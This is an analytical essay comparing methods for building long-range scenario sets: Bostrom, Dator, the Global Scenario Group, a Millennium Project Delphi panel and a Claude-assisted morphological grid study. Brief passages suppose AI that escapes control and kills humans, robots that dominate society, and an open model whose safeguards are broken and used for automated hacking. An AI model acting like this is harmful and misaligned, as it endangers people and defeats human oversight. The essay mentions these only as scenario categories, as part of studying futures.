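Both papers treat it as unlikely that humanity will stay near today's level for long. Bostrom finds a permanent halt at this level implausible because it would mean humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, it would be almost fifty times larger by 2100.

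A plateau at a higher level needs a cause, and Bostrom examines three. First, physical laws might forbid anything more advanced, but he sees no sign that they do. Second, the technology might be too difficult. But if researchers can divide a problem into feasible steps, difficulty only delays them, and a true barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This argument rests on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Third, humanity might choose to stop. Every country would have to give up research for good, and Bostrom suspects that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce this would itself make society posthuman.

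His reply to the third cause is nearly true by definition. If a surveillance state kept the world unchanged for 50,000 years, most people would call that a plateau. Bostrom can call it posthuman only because his definition includes any change of similar size to those he lists. Later in the paper, he accepts that a very stable political system of this kind could make a plateau more lasting than recurrent collapse.

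Baum and colleagues add that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, so no civilization confined to Earth can last forever. That limit is too distant to matter much for scenarios set in the year 3000. Their more relevant argument is that farming and industry have already overturned earlier ways of life. They concede that today's civilization may be more durable than they think, but say that people living in it could just as easily overestimate its durability.

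Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse is the least stable pattern. Whatever causes the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has a 5 per cent chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, the chance that the pattern lasts 50 cycles is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and it approaches zero as the cycles continue.

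Bostrom allows that the cycles could go on indefinitely, but only if the chance of escape shrank quickly enough. If it started at 5 per cent and halved with each cycle, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the cycles never ended. The chance of escape might shrink if, as Baum and colleagues tentatively expect, each new civilization is smaller than the last, mainly because fossil fuels will be scarcer. This would make a breakthrough less likely, but extinction could become more likely, since small populations are easier to wipe out.

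A plateau's instability matters more over longer horizons. If a plateau has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. A scenario set that ends in 2100 therefore needs a plateau, but one that ends in the year 100,000 could perhaps omit it.

Steady exponential expansion cannot last either. Baum and colleagues imagine a civilization that already gets as much as it can from every region it occupies, so it can grow only by taking up more space. If it spreads from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, it fills a sphere whose radius increases in proportion to time, so its volume increases with the cube of time. After *t* years, its yearly growth rate is about 3/*t*, which is 3 per cent after 100 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after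 3,000. Kardashev's steady 1 per cent would be impossible after about 300 years, even if the civilization spread at the speed of light.

### Dividing futures by beliefs and values

A graph of technology or population leaves out why people live as they do. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, starts instead from what people believe about the future. Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, collected images of the future from corporate plans, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. He concluded that nearly all of them belong to one of four groups:

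- Continued Growth: the economy keeps growing. Dator calls this the official view of all modern governments and organizations.
- Collapse: war, disease, environmental damage or some other cause reduces society to a lower level of development or kills everyone.
- Discipline: people give up on endless growth and organize society around survival, fair distribution, or religious, cultural or natural values.
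- Transformation: robotics, genetic engineering and similar technologies turn all life, including humanity, into a new posthuman form.

The groups differ in their assumptions about how the world works, so high, medium and low versions of economic growth would all count as one image. Discipline has no close counterpart in the schemes of Bostrom or Baum and colleagues, where it would probably count as a plateau. A world that has chosen to live simply and one whose research has stalled could follow the same line on a graph, but life in them would be very different.

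Dator accepts that some images seem to belong to two groups. He also says that his groups leave out the belief, once common in slowly changing societies, that the future will be much like the past, and the fatalistic belief that nobody can know or influence it. Bostrom, by contrast, includes an unchanging world and then argues against it.

People who expect Collapse or favour Discipline often believe that an economy cannot keep growing on a finite planet, but Dator himself does not call any of the four futures unstable. He maintains that all four are equally probable in the long run, though he gives no argument for this. The claim also depends on how he groups the futures. In an exercise for students at the International Space University, he used five futures, two of which were versions of growth. Weighting the five equally would give growth a 40 per cent chance, while weighting the four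 groups equally would give it 25 per cent. Wigley and Raper had the same problem when they weighted the SRES scenarios equally.

Equal treatment makes more sense as a rule for running a workshop, because Dator wants people to question their assumption that the present will continue. At an event in Hawaii in 2006, organizers divided more than 500 people among four rooms, each furnished as one of the futures, and moved them to a different room after 45 minutes. Dator insists on including at least one example of each future, even though clients have often preferred to avoid Collapse. Scenario builders who work from a grid of factors also use his four names as labels.

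The Global Scenario Group combined values with a concern for the environment. The Stockholm Environment Institute convened this international group in 1995. In *Journey to Earthland*, the physicist Paul Raskin recalls that it grew out of a project he had started in 1990, because there were plenty of specialized reports on the world but few that looked at it as a whole. Raskin, Banuri and colleagues (2002), in *Great Transition*, brought the group's work together, and Raskin (2006), in *World Lines*, summarizes its three classes, each with two variants:

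- Conventional Worlds: today's dominant values and institutions spread. In Market Forces, governments rely on free trade and deregulation. In Policy Reform, they also act together to reduce poverty and protect the environment.
- Barbarization: crises overwhelm society's ability to cope. In Fortress World, elites live in protected enclaves and rule an impoverished majority. In Breakdown, conflict spreads and institutions collapse.
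- Great Transitions: people come to value solidarity, quality of life and nature over consumption. In Eco-communalism, they withdraw into small local communities. In the New Sustainability Paradigm, they build a connected global society with many regional cultures.

The classes differ in whether existing values and institutions continue, break down or give way to new ones. According to Raskin, the outcome depends on two critical uncertainties: how severe the coming global crises are and how people respond to them. One class can also turn into another, as when neglected problems in a Conventional World lead to Barbarization.

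Raskin argues that Conventional Worlds are unstable because they must reverse environmental damage while promoting the consumerism and economic growth that drive both that damage and inequality. Market Forces is especially vulnerable, since markets react to prices and have no mechanism for preventing slow, systemic problems. Once stress has built up, an event that a healthy society would survive can push a weakened one into crisis. He also doubts that Eco-communalism could last, because detached communities are hard to maintain in such an interconnected world. In the same summary he gives no comparable reason to doubt the New Sustainability Paradigm, the future he wants, although a worldwide change in values might be just as hard to sustain.

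Classes defined by values are also harder to check against events than a population path, which can be compared with recorded figures. Twenty years after *Great Transition* appeared, Raskin (2022) made the title question of *Which Future Are We Living In?* the theme of an online discussion.

The Global Scenario Group's classes cover only social change in the twenty-first century, so they omit many possible futures. Raskin mentions asteroid strikes, runaway technology and world war, but puts them in a "zone of catastrophe" that he declines to explore.

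### Where a machine civilization belongs

Suppose humans build machines that can maintain and improve themselves. Some centuries later the last human dies, and the machines run a thriving civilization for another million years. Whether this future counts as extinction depends on whether a scheme defines the term by the loss of humans alone or by the loss of their machine successors as well. How far humans lost control of the machines beforehand is a separate question.

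| Scheme | Where the machine civilization belongs |
|---|---|
| Kardashev | Type I, II or III, depending on its energy use |
| Bostrom | Posthumanity or extinction |
| Baum and colleagues | Technological transformation, and possibly astronomical or catastrophe as well |
| Dator | Transformation or Collapse |
| Global Scenario Group | No class |

For Bostrom, the answer depends on whether the machines continue humanity or merely come after it. He writes that the species could end by developing into something else, which he discusses under posthumanity, or by dying out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation", which he classes as extinction. If people had gradually copied their minds into computers, the machines would be a continuation. If the machines had killed everyone and cared about nothing that humans valued, most people would call it extinction, even though a replacement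 would exist. Bostrom does not explain what makes a replacement meaningful. A shorter essay of his, also called *The Future of Humanity*, suggests a broad reading, since it includes a world dominated by artificial minds among humanity's possible futures.

Baum and colleagues define "human civilization" as any civilization that traces back to the people alive today, including one led by robots that humans or their descendants engineered. A civilization led by such robots is therefore a human one that has gone through a technological transformation, and it becomes astronomical if it settles other planets. With this definition, they don't have to keep asking whether a civilization is still human. But they also list AI that gets out of control and harms people as a catastrophe. If the machines had killed the last humans, the same future would count as both a catastrophe and a success for human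 civilization.

Dator's classification of a future shaped by very powerful technology would depend on who is imagining it. His reading list puts the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* under Collapse and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* under Transformation. Both concern the effects of such technology, which Joy feared and Kurzweil looked forward to. Raskin's closest example is self-replicating robots that overwhelm human defences, which he leaves in the zone of catastrophe.

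Because of these disagreements, two people could agree on every detail of the machine civilization and on its probability, yet give very different figures for the chance of human extinction. Builders can avoid this by replacing the single label with separate questions: whether any humans are alive, whether a civilization that humans started still exists, and whether it is growing.

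## Building a set from an expert panel

Scenario builders can also work from the bottom up, by asking a panel of experts which factors will matter and writing stories from the answers. The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) describes a study that did this for the year 3000. The Millennium Project is a think tank that mostly studies the next 25 or 50 years. It carried out the study in 1999 and 2000 with the Foundation for the Future, whose Humanity 3000 seminars brought together scientists, social scientists and futurists.

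The organizers wanted to identify present-day factors that deserve more attention because they could affect humanity's long-term survival.

### The panel and its questions

The panel consisted of people from the seminars and others the organizers found through the project's regional branches, research institutes, internet searches and published work. It was not a representative sample of experts or of humanity. People who agree to describe the world in a thousand years may well expect more change than their colleagues.

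In the first round, the panel received a questionnaire on 19 factors, which the organizers had taken from seminar participants' statements and the project's earlier work. Panellists rated each factor from 1 to 5 on three scales:

- Plausibility: how plausible it is that the factor will influence the human condition in 1,000 years, from "almost impossible" to "absolutely certain".
- Importance: how much it would affect the human condition if it did occur, from trivial to overwhelming.
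- Policy influence: how far policy or funding could change its course, from not at all to entirely.

They also described how each factor might develop, what would mark its progress after 100, 500 and 1,000 years, and which unlikely consequences were worth considering. The organizers suggested answering each question in a sentence or two, and the answers filled about 100 pages.

The organizers then multiplied each factor's three average ratings to get an index, which could range from 1 to 125. Human-environment dynamics, meaning the interplay of population, resources and civilization, came top:

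4.114 × 4.163 × 4.095 ≈ 70.1

| Rank | Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Policy influence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-environment dynamics | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.1 |
| 2 | Human genetic engineering | 4.302 | 3.951 | 4.098 | 69.7 |
| 3 | Abundant safe energy | 3.753 | 4.250 | 4.341 | 69.2 |
| 4 | Nanotechnology | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.6 |
| 5 | Forms of governance | 3.091 | 4.429 | 4.000 | 54.8 |
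| 6 | Increasing intelligence | 3.667 | 4.024 | 3.548 | 52.4 |
| 7 | Major climate change | 3.761 | 3.977 | 3.444 | 51.5 |
| 8 | Control over forces that could destroy humanity | 2.891 | 4.341 | 3.788 | 47.5 |
| 9 | Conscious technology (humans merging with machines) | 3.545 | 3.548 | 3.738 | 47.0 |
| 10 | Shared visions of the future | 3.111 | 3.744 | 3.476 | 40.5 |
| 11 | Ability to avoid abrupt climate change | 2.844 | 4.163 | 3.233 | 38.3 |
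| 12 | Family and gender relations | 3.444 | 3.520 | 3.088 | 37.4 |
| 13 | A philosophy that supports common ideals | 3.000 | 3.538 | 3.308 | 35.1 |
| 14 | Conscious evolution (towards a more spiritual outlook) | 2.974 | 3.556 | 3.222 | 34.1 |
| 15 | Space migration | 3.093 | 2.977 | 3.651 | 33.6 |
| 16 | A global ethical system | 2.930 | 3.100 | 3.525 | 32.0 |
| 17 | Contact with extraterrestrials | 2.359 | 3.876 | 2.811 | 25.7 |
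| 18 | Effective immortality | 2.643 | 2.825 | 2.825 | 21.1 |
| 19 | Communication with other species | 2.425 | 2.744 | 3.051 | 20.3 |

The published results call the fifth factor "Forms of Movement", apparently by mistake, since the questionnaire asked about governance.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The index resembles a calculation of expected benefit, since a factor deserves attention if it is likely to matter, would matter a lot and responds to policy. Multiplying these three is correct if each is a true quantity, such as a probability or a sum of money. But the panel's ratings are ordinal, so they rank the labels without measuring the distance between them. For example, "almost certain" scores 4 and "maybe" scores 2, but the first is not necessarily twice as probable.

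The choice of numbers can change which factor ranks higher, even when the experts' judgements stay the same. Suppose factor A scores 5 for plausibility and 3 on the other two scales, while factor B scores 3 for plausibility and 4 on the others. Multiplying the scores gives A 45 and B 48. If the plausibility scores are replaced with probabilities that fit their labels, say 100 per cent for "absolutely certain" and 50 per cent for "reasonably plausible", A gets 9 and B gets 8.

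The Millennium Project's ranking would change little if its scales ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. Every average would fall by 1, conscious technology would move ahead of control over forces that could destroy humanity, and the other 17 factors would keep their places. But the top factor's index would go from about 3.5 times the lowest to 6 times, so the ratio between two factors' indexes doesn't measure how much more attention one deserves than the other. The index also doesn't clearly separate the top three factors. Human-environment dynamics would have come third if its average plausibility had been 4.05 instead of 4.114.

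Averages also hide disagreement. If half a panel gave a factor 5 on every scale and the other half gave it 1, its index would be 27, the same as if everyone had given it 3. And panellists did not always rate the same thing. One gave genetic engineering the top score for plausibility because it already existed. Another asked whether humanity would count as destroyed if most people chose to replace themselves with a superior successor, and a third did not know what "conscious evolution" meant.

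The three separate columns are more useful than the index. The panel considered governance the most important factor and control over forces that could destroy humanity the second most important, but the two rank fifth and eighth in the index, mainly because panellists doubted that either would come about. Someone worried about extinction might see that doubt as a reason to pay more attention to controlling those forces.

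### From answers to six stories

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon, the project's directors, turned the panel's written answers into six scenarios. Glenn was the main author of three:

- "Still Alive at 3000": humanity has survived cyber and biological wars, with 10 billion people on Earth and 50 billion in space.
- "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix": humans die out and artificial life forms outlast them.
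- "The Great Divides": people who reject advanced technology, people who have merged with it and independent artificial life forms exist side by side.

Gordon was the main author of the others:

- "It's About Time": a professor in a toga lectures on the history of time travel.
- "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire": robots come to dominate society, then lose their power.
- "ETI Disappoints After Nine Centuries": people search the sky for extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) and find none.

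The written answers often conflicted. On abrupt climate change, one panellist calculated that human energy use, growing by 2.9 per cent a year from 10¹³ watts, would reach about 10¹⁷ watts by 2300. That is ten times the power of the Earth's weather system, so people would be able to set the weather like a thermostat. Another panellist thought humanity would probably never have much influence over such forces, and attributed the idea of control to hubris. Ratings can be averaged, but someone writing a story has to choose one of these views or avoid the subject.

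Glenn and Gordon chose topics that seemed to touch on most of the crucial factors and let them explore long-term developments. This left a lot to their judgement, and the panel's ratings do not explain their choices. Contact with extraterrestrials ranked 17th of 19 factors, and last for both plausibility and policy influence, yet it has its own scenario. In Gordon's defence, the panel ranked it ninth for importance, and in the scenario contact never happens, which fits the panel's doubts. But time travel, which is not one of the 19 factors, also has its own scenario. Human-environment dynamics, the top-ranked factor, has none, and one panellist complained that none of the six scenarios properly settled humanity's relationship with nature. The ratings match the scenarios' details better than their topics, since genetic engineering and nanotechnology, ranked second and fourth, appear in most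 of them.

In the second round, panellists received the ratings and the draft scenarios, and Glenn and Gordon asked them for corrections and additions. The two accepted many small changes. For example, a draft said that museums had captured the folly of human civilization. A panellist asked about the glory, and the final version mentions both. They also corrected a passage that said the Sun might burn out within a million years.

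The broader criticisms had less effect. Several panellists objected that technology drove every story, while social and spiritual change followed. One asked whether women had written any of the scenarios and whether all the authors were American. Another asked for the basis of each story, and for branching paths instead of a single line of events. A third recommended dropping the ETI scenario. The final set has the same six titles as the draft.

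Panellists also wrote five scenarios, which the project published in an appendix. Some fill obvious gaps. In Gerald Nordley's "Boring Progress as Usual", most technologies have come close to their physical limits by 3000 and improve only slowly. Allen Tough's "Joining the Galaxy-Wide Union" includes the successful contact that Gordon's story lacks. In comments accompanying an online version of Gordon and Glenn's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected many of the changes to come much earlier than the scenarios place them. The pace of technological progress was therefore a clear candidate for a critical uncertainty, but Glenn and Gordon did not use it to distinguish the six scenarios.

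### The Delphi method and the pull of the median

The study's design derives from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed to combine expert opinions. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced questioning experts in several rounds, with controlled feedback in between. Interest in the method grew after Gordon and Helmer used it to forecast technological events.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method. Participants answer anonymously, so nobody defers to the most senior or talkative person. Between rounds, the organizers send everyone a summary of the answers, typically the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters). Finally, the group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, of the last round's answers, so participants do not have to agree.

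Dalkey and his colleagues tested the method in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked questions whose answers the students could estimate but did not know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and quartiles, their answers moved closer together. The group median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64 per cent of the changes were improvements.

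Part of the improvement came about because students who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate than those who changed theirs. Suppose the true answer is 100, half the group say 110 and keep that answer, and the other half say 200. The average is 155. If the second half now move to 155, the average falls to 132.5, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything new about the question.

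However, students revised their answers mainly because those answers were far from the median, and much less because they were far from the truth. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence" because the spread of answers shrank more than the error did. Agreement after feedback was therefore a weaker sign of accuracy than the same amount of agreement before it. Asking students with outlying answers for their reasons, and circulating those reasons, did not make the group more accurate.

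These results may not carry over to questions about the year 3000. The students had some relevant knowledge, and the more accurate ones tended to stick to their answers, but panellists who do the same on questions about the next millennium may just be stubborn. Dalkey distinguished opinion, which has some evidence behind it, from speculation, which has little or none, and found it hard to say how useful refined speculation would be to a decision-maker.

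The Millennium Project partly avoided this problem because its published index uses the first-round ratings, which panellists gave before they saw the group's results. The second round was mainly about the stories. This approach suits a scenario set better than a standard Delphi exercise, because builders need contrasting futures and a panel that has converged on the median offers only one. Glenn and Gordon could have gone further by sorting panellists who disagreed into groups and writing a story for each group.

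Newer versions of the method have no separate rounds. For a 2026 survey, the Millennium Project used a "real-time Delphi" platform, where participants can return as often as they like to see the group's responses. This saves months of waiting but doesn't reduce participants' tendency to move their answers toward the group median.

### What the Humanity 3000 review recommended

The Foundation for the Future also commissioned a comparison of methods for looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead. Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, bases four recommendations on that work:

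- Combine several methods and examine each issue at several depths. For environmental damage, this would mean looking at the damage itself, the policies behind it and the beliefs behind the policies.
- Look as far into the past as into the future.
- Interpret important factors and long-term projections in the light of macrohistory, the study of large patterns in the rise and fall of civilizations.
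- Concentrate on changes in what people count as knowledge, such as the shift from medieval Christian to modern thought in Europe.

*Epistemes and the Long Term Future* (Inayatullah, 2002) gives examples of macrohistory. The Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar believed that workers, warriors, intellectuals and merchants dominate society in turn, and then the cycle starts again. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin believed that societies swing between devotion to ideas and devotion to pleasure and wealth. On either view, a scenario in which global markets keep growing until 3000 is naive.

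Inayatullah argues that lists of factors tend to restate present concerns, because people imagine fantastic new technologies but assume the basic ideas of their own time will last. The Millennium 3000 ratings partly support this. The top four factors were the environment, genetic engineering, energy and nanotechnology, all prominent topics in 1999. That does not make them wrong, since any civilization will need energy.

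The case for macrohistory is weaker. There have been few civilizations to compare, the stages are loosely defined, and Sarkar and Sorokin found different patterns in the same past. Inayatullah had also co-edited a book on macrohistory, so his review favours a field he already worked in. The review used no quantitative studies, and nobody can yet check its claim that these methods give more valid results.

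Looking back a thousand years is useful even without a theory of historical cycles. Experts in the year 1000 could have named war, harvests, disease and religion as factors that would shape the next millennium, but they could hardly have foreseen experimental science or the steam engine, which changed all four. A panel today can't list the equivalent developments for the year 3000, but its organizers could ask what would make each factor it names irrelevant.

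## Building a set from a grid of factors

The Millennium Project's panel rated factors one at a time, so its ratings could not show which outcomes belong together in one scenario. Builders who use a grid work this out explicitly. They list the values each factor could take, combine them and discard the combinations that don't make sense. A reader who thinks a particular future is missing from the finished set can find the step that removed it and dispute the reason.

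### Two axes and four scenarios

The simplest grid has two factors with two values each. Builders take the two critical uncertainties they consider most important, draw each as a line between two extremes, and cross the lines to form four quadrants. They then write a story for each quadrant. The four SRES storylines follow this pattern, with global integration on one axis and people's priorities on the other.

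Four stories are easy to remember, and the method guarantees that they contrast. But it leaves out most combinations of the remaining factors. Five yes-or-no factors have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so each quadrant contains eight, and the builders describe only one of the eight. The set also depends heavily on which of the ten possible pairs of factors they pick.

If two factors tend to move together, builders will also struggle to write convincing stories for two of the four quadrants. With national income and life expectancy as the axes, for example, one of these quadrants holds rich countries where people die young and the other holds poor countries where they live long.

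Two axes can also hide large differences within a quadrant. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. Its axes are whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", progress is gradual and many actors have capable models. In one ending, the largest training run disappoints, investors lose interest and the public gets cheap, useful tools. In the other, a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms shops and town governments. Both endings are gradual and decentralized, but they differ in how capable the open models become and whether the safeguards hold, which neither axis measures.

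### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle many factors. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to survey the possible kinds of jet engine. Scenario builders break a question into factors and list the possible values of each. Each combination of one value per factor is a candidate scenario.

The number of candidates quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Builders therefore use a cross-consistency assessment, in which they judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so they make only 720 judgements. If two values cannot both be true, they delete every combination that contains both.

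Checking values in pairs can miss contradictions, because three values can be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together. A government can combine low taxes with high spending if it borrows, low taxes with a balanced budget if it spends little, and high spending with a balanced budget if it taxes heavily, but it can't have low taxes, high spending and a balanced budget at once. Builders have to catch such cases by reading through the combinations that pass the pairwise check.

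### From 5,760 combinations to ten

The thousand-year study by Haqq-Misra and colleagues shows the whole procedure. They used two grids, one for society and one for technology. Today's ideologies may mean nothing in a thousand years, so they kept the values very general. The society grid has three factors:

- Economy: scarcity, or plenty (most resources are practically unlimited).
- Politics: rule by one, by few, by all or by none.
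- Social structure: hierarchical, or distributed (people mostly deal with one another as equals).

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The present world counts as scarcity, rule by few and hierarchy.

The technology grid has five factors:

- How far technology and the living world overlap, from completely to not at all (five values).
- Whether most technology is in one place, two places, several places or spread out with no centre (four values).
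- Whether technology evolves without a plan or follows a design (two values).
- The most advanced role that technology plays: helping people deal with the physical world, giving them access to a symbolic world they could not otherwise reach, or acting with no human involved (three values).
- The size of the smallest connected parts: below a nanometre, between a nanometre and a micrometre, or above a micrometre (three values).

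These have 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations, and the two grids together have 16 × 360 = 5,760.

The researchers then scored every pair of values within each grid from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). One pair they rejected was rule by one with a distributed society, which removed two of the 16 social combinations, one with scarcity and one with plenty. The pair is unlikely because a ruler normally needs officials, who outrank everybody else, but it isn't a logical contradiction. A ruler who abolished every rank below their own, or who governed through machines, could leave the rest of the population fairly equal. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that their assessment removes unlikely qualities as well as impossible ones, so their deletions are partly judgements of probability.

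In the society grid, they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which eliminated eight of the 20. Three combinations survived:

- Scarcity, rule by one and hierarchy, which they call "philosopher-king".
- Scarcity, rule by few and hierarchy, or "survival of the fittest".
- Plenty, rule by all and a distributed society, or "pure democracy".

In the technology grid, they kept only pairs that scored 3, which eliminated 50 of the 113 pairs and left eleven combinations. Each combination of five values contains ten pairs, and a single eliminated pair rules it out, so removing 44 per cent of the pairs removed 97 per cent of the combinations. The stricter cut-off made a large grid easier to handle, but it meant that they removed moderately consistent pairs about technology while keeping equally consistent ones about politics.

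The deletions removed some important futures. Four of the original 16 combinations had rule by none, and all four were deleted, so the set contains no world in which global political order has broken down or never formed. Plenty appears only with rule by all, which excludes a world where machines produce abundance and a small elite controls it. Many people would consider such a world at least as plausible as worldwide direct democracy.

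The technology grid no longer includes any future whose smallest connected parts are larger than a micrometre, which the paper compares to "steampunk". As a result, the grid gives technology in "Living with the Land", one of the ten final scenarios, the same microscopic scale as today's, even though people in that scenario live by subsistence with simple tools and crafts.

Three societies and eleven technologies make 33 pairings. Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave each society and technology a guiding myth, such as "survival of the fittest", and accepted a pairing only if its two myths seemed compatible. They accepted 16 pairings. Pure democracy fitted ten of the eleven technologies, rule by few fitted five, and rule by one fitted only the technology most like today's. This matching is the least convincing step because it relies on a yes-or-no judgement about myths. In one scenario a small elite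 re-engineers Mars, and it is hard to see why a single ruler could not do the same.

Some of the eleven technologies differed only in detail, so the researchers grouped them into six clusters. That reduced the 16 pairings to ten scenarios, or 0.17 per cent of the original number of combinations.

| Scenario | Rule and economy | The world in a thousand years | Population | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
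| Big Brother is Watching | One; scarcity | An autocrat rations resources on a heavily monitored, urban Earth | 30 billion | Growth, 0.12% a year |
| Wild West | Few; scarcity | Competition for dwindling resources, with cities on the Moon and Mars | 100 billion | Growth, 0.26% a year |
| Golden Age | All; plenty | Everyone has what they need, and power is widely spread | 10 billion | Stable |
| Living with the Land | Few; scarcity | People have lost high technology and live by subsistence | 400 million | Collapsed, then stable |
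| Transhumanism | All; plenty | People have redesigned nature, made Mars habitable and begun to merge with technology | 40 billion | Stable |
| Sword of Damocles | Few; scarcity | Life depends on finely tuned engineering that could fail | 200 billion | Growth, 0.35% a year |
| Restoration | All; plenty | After a collapse, people use simple technology to repair nature | 4 billion | Collapsed, then stable |
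| Ouroboros | Few; scarcity | Oligarchs extract what they can from Earth before the next collapse | 30 billion at its height | Oscillating |
| Deus Ex Machina | All; plenty | Sentient AI has left Earth and spread across the solar system | 200 trillion | Growth, 0.98% a year |
| Out of Eden | All; plenty | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine, and its supporters live in space | 30 billion | Stable |

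Four of the ten scenarios are still growing after a thousand years, three have levelled off above today's energy use, two have collapsed and settled at a lower level, and one swings between growth and collapse. None ends in extinction, because the researchers chose from the start to study only technology from civilizations with living people. Only "Deus Ex Machina" comes close to the 1 per cent growth that Kardashev assumed, and its growth comes from machines.

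The growth rates in energy use add little information because they follow from the populations that Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose. They multiplied each scenario's population by 75 gigajoules per person per year, enough for a good life today. "Wild West" has about 13 times today's population, so it uses about 13 times as much energy. Over a thousand years, that is a growth rate of ln(13) / 1,000, or 0.26 per cent a year.

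By the same formula, the 200 trillion inhabitants of "Deus Ex Machina" would use about 10²⁵ joules a year, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yet the scenario includes parts of a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that the paper describes as capturing a large fraction of its energy. A cross-consistency assessment can't detect this kind of mismatch, because it arises when the builders fill in details after making the grid.

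In a 2025 follow-up, Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that all ten scenarios start from today's Earth and assume that humans remain a single species. Technology on another planet might have little in common with ours, so variations on Earth's future could be a poor guide to it. They suggest extending the scenarios to 10,000 or 100,000 years to widen the range.

### Worldbuilding

A line in a grid such as "plenty, rule by all, distributed" tells an astronomer nothing about what to look for. Haqq-Misra and colleagues therefore used worldbuilding, which novelists, game designers and military planners also use, to turn each combination into a detailed world. They designed their own sequence of steps:

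1. Assumptions. They start from the scenario's values in the two grids and add five assumptions common to all ten: humans still exist, they have not split into several species, no other land animal makes technology, aliens have not interfered, and a thousand years have passed.

2. Description. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, writes 300 to 500 words about the world's politics, economy, society and technology. The researchers check the text against the assumptions, have Claude revise it until it breaks none of them, and then edit it themselves.

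3. Places. They add a history that leads from the present to the scenario. They also decide which planets and moons people or machines occupy and how many people live on each.

4. Needs. They work out how people meet their needs on each world, using a list of nine by the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef. Food, shelter and other means of subsistence are compulsory, as is protection. The others, such as leisure and identity, are optional. The answers determine how much land goes to farms, cities and wilderness.

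5. Technology. They describe what people have built in cities, in the countryside, underground, at sea, in the air and in space.

6. Detection. They list what a distant observer could see of all this, such as pollution, city lights or radio signals, and recommend how to search for it.

The researchers put needs before technology because they believe that people build things to solve problems. They think Kardashev's projection went wrong because it left out what anyone would use the energy for.

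The steps produce definite numbers. To estimate a planet's industrial pollution, for instance, the researchers divided its population and its urban land by Earth's today, then averaged the two ratios. "Golden Age" has about 1.27 times as many people and 5.5 times as much urban land, so its pollution is (1.27 + 5.5) / 2, or about 3.4 times today's. For some other scenarios, they adjusted the figure to fit the story, for example by adding machines that clean the air. The formula is easy to check, but nothing supports giving the two ratios equal weight or assuming that a city in a thousand years will pollute as much as one today.

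Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge that other people following the same steps could end up with quite different worlds. They see this as a reflection of real uncertainty, not a weakness. That is reasonable as long as readers know which details come from the grid and which from the writers. The grid doesn't require "Golden Age", for example, to have 10 billion people or settlements on the Moon. The researchers also warn against using the number of scenarios that share a feature to estimate how common it is. Nine of the ten worlds leak radio signals, but this doesn't mean that 90 per cent of civilizations would.

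In "Transhumanism", "Deus Ex Machina" and "Out of Eden", Earth's air has the same composition as before farming began. An astronomer who studied only that air would conclude that the planet had life but no technology, even though technology had spread through the rest of the solar system. These details led to the useful finding that an advanced civilization could be very hard to see, which would have been hard to foresee from a single growth curve.

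### What Claude did in the study

Claude also helped with the grids by making a first assessment of the pairs, with short arguments for and against the consistency of each, and by describing the surviving combinations in ordinary language. Some technologies looked so similar in these descriptions that the researchers grouped them. The researchers chose the clusters, the myths and the final scores themselves.

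They report that Claude saved a lot of time but got some assessments wrong, so they reviewed every pair by hand. The paper doesn't give the number of errors, so readers can't tell how much the review mattered. Checking Claude's assessments also isn't the same as judging the pairs independently, because someone who has just read a fluent argument that two values clash may be slower to think of a world in which they don't. A simple test would be to have a few people score the same pairs without seeing Claude's arguments and compare the results.

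### Two sets about the near future of AI

The UK Government Office for Science also used a grid for its scenarios of AI in 2030. That horizon is far too short to count as long-range, but the Office documented its method unusually well. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how staff built the first set in 2023. They used research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties and group them into five: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate. More than 70 experts contributed.

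The Office gave each of the five factors two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" needed to keep the number manageable. Testing each outcome against every other eliminated the implausible combinations and left 13. Experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and the Office wrote up five.

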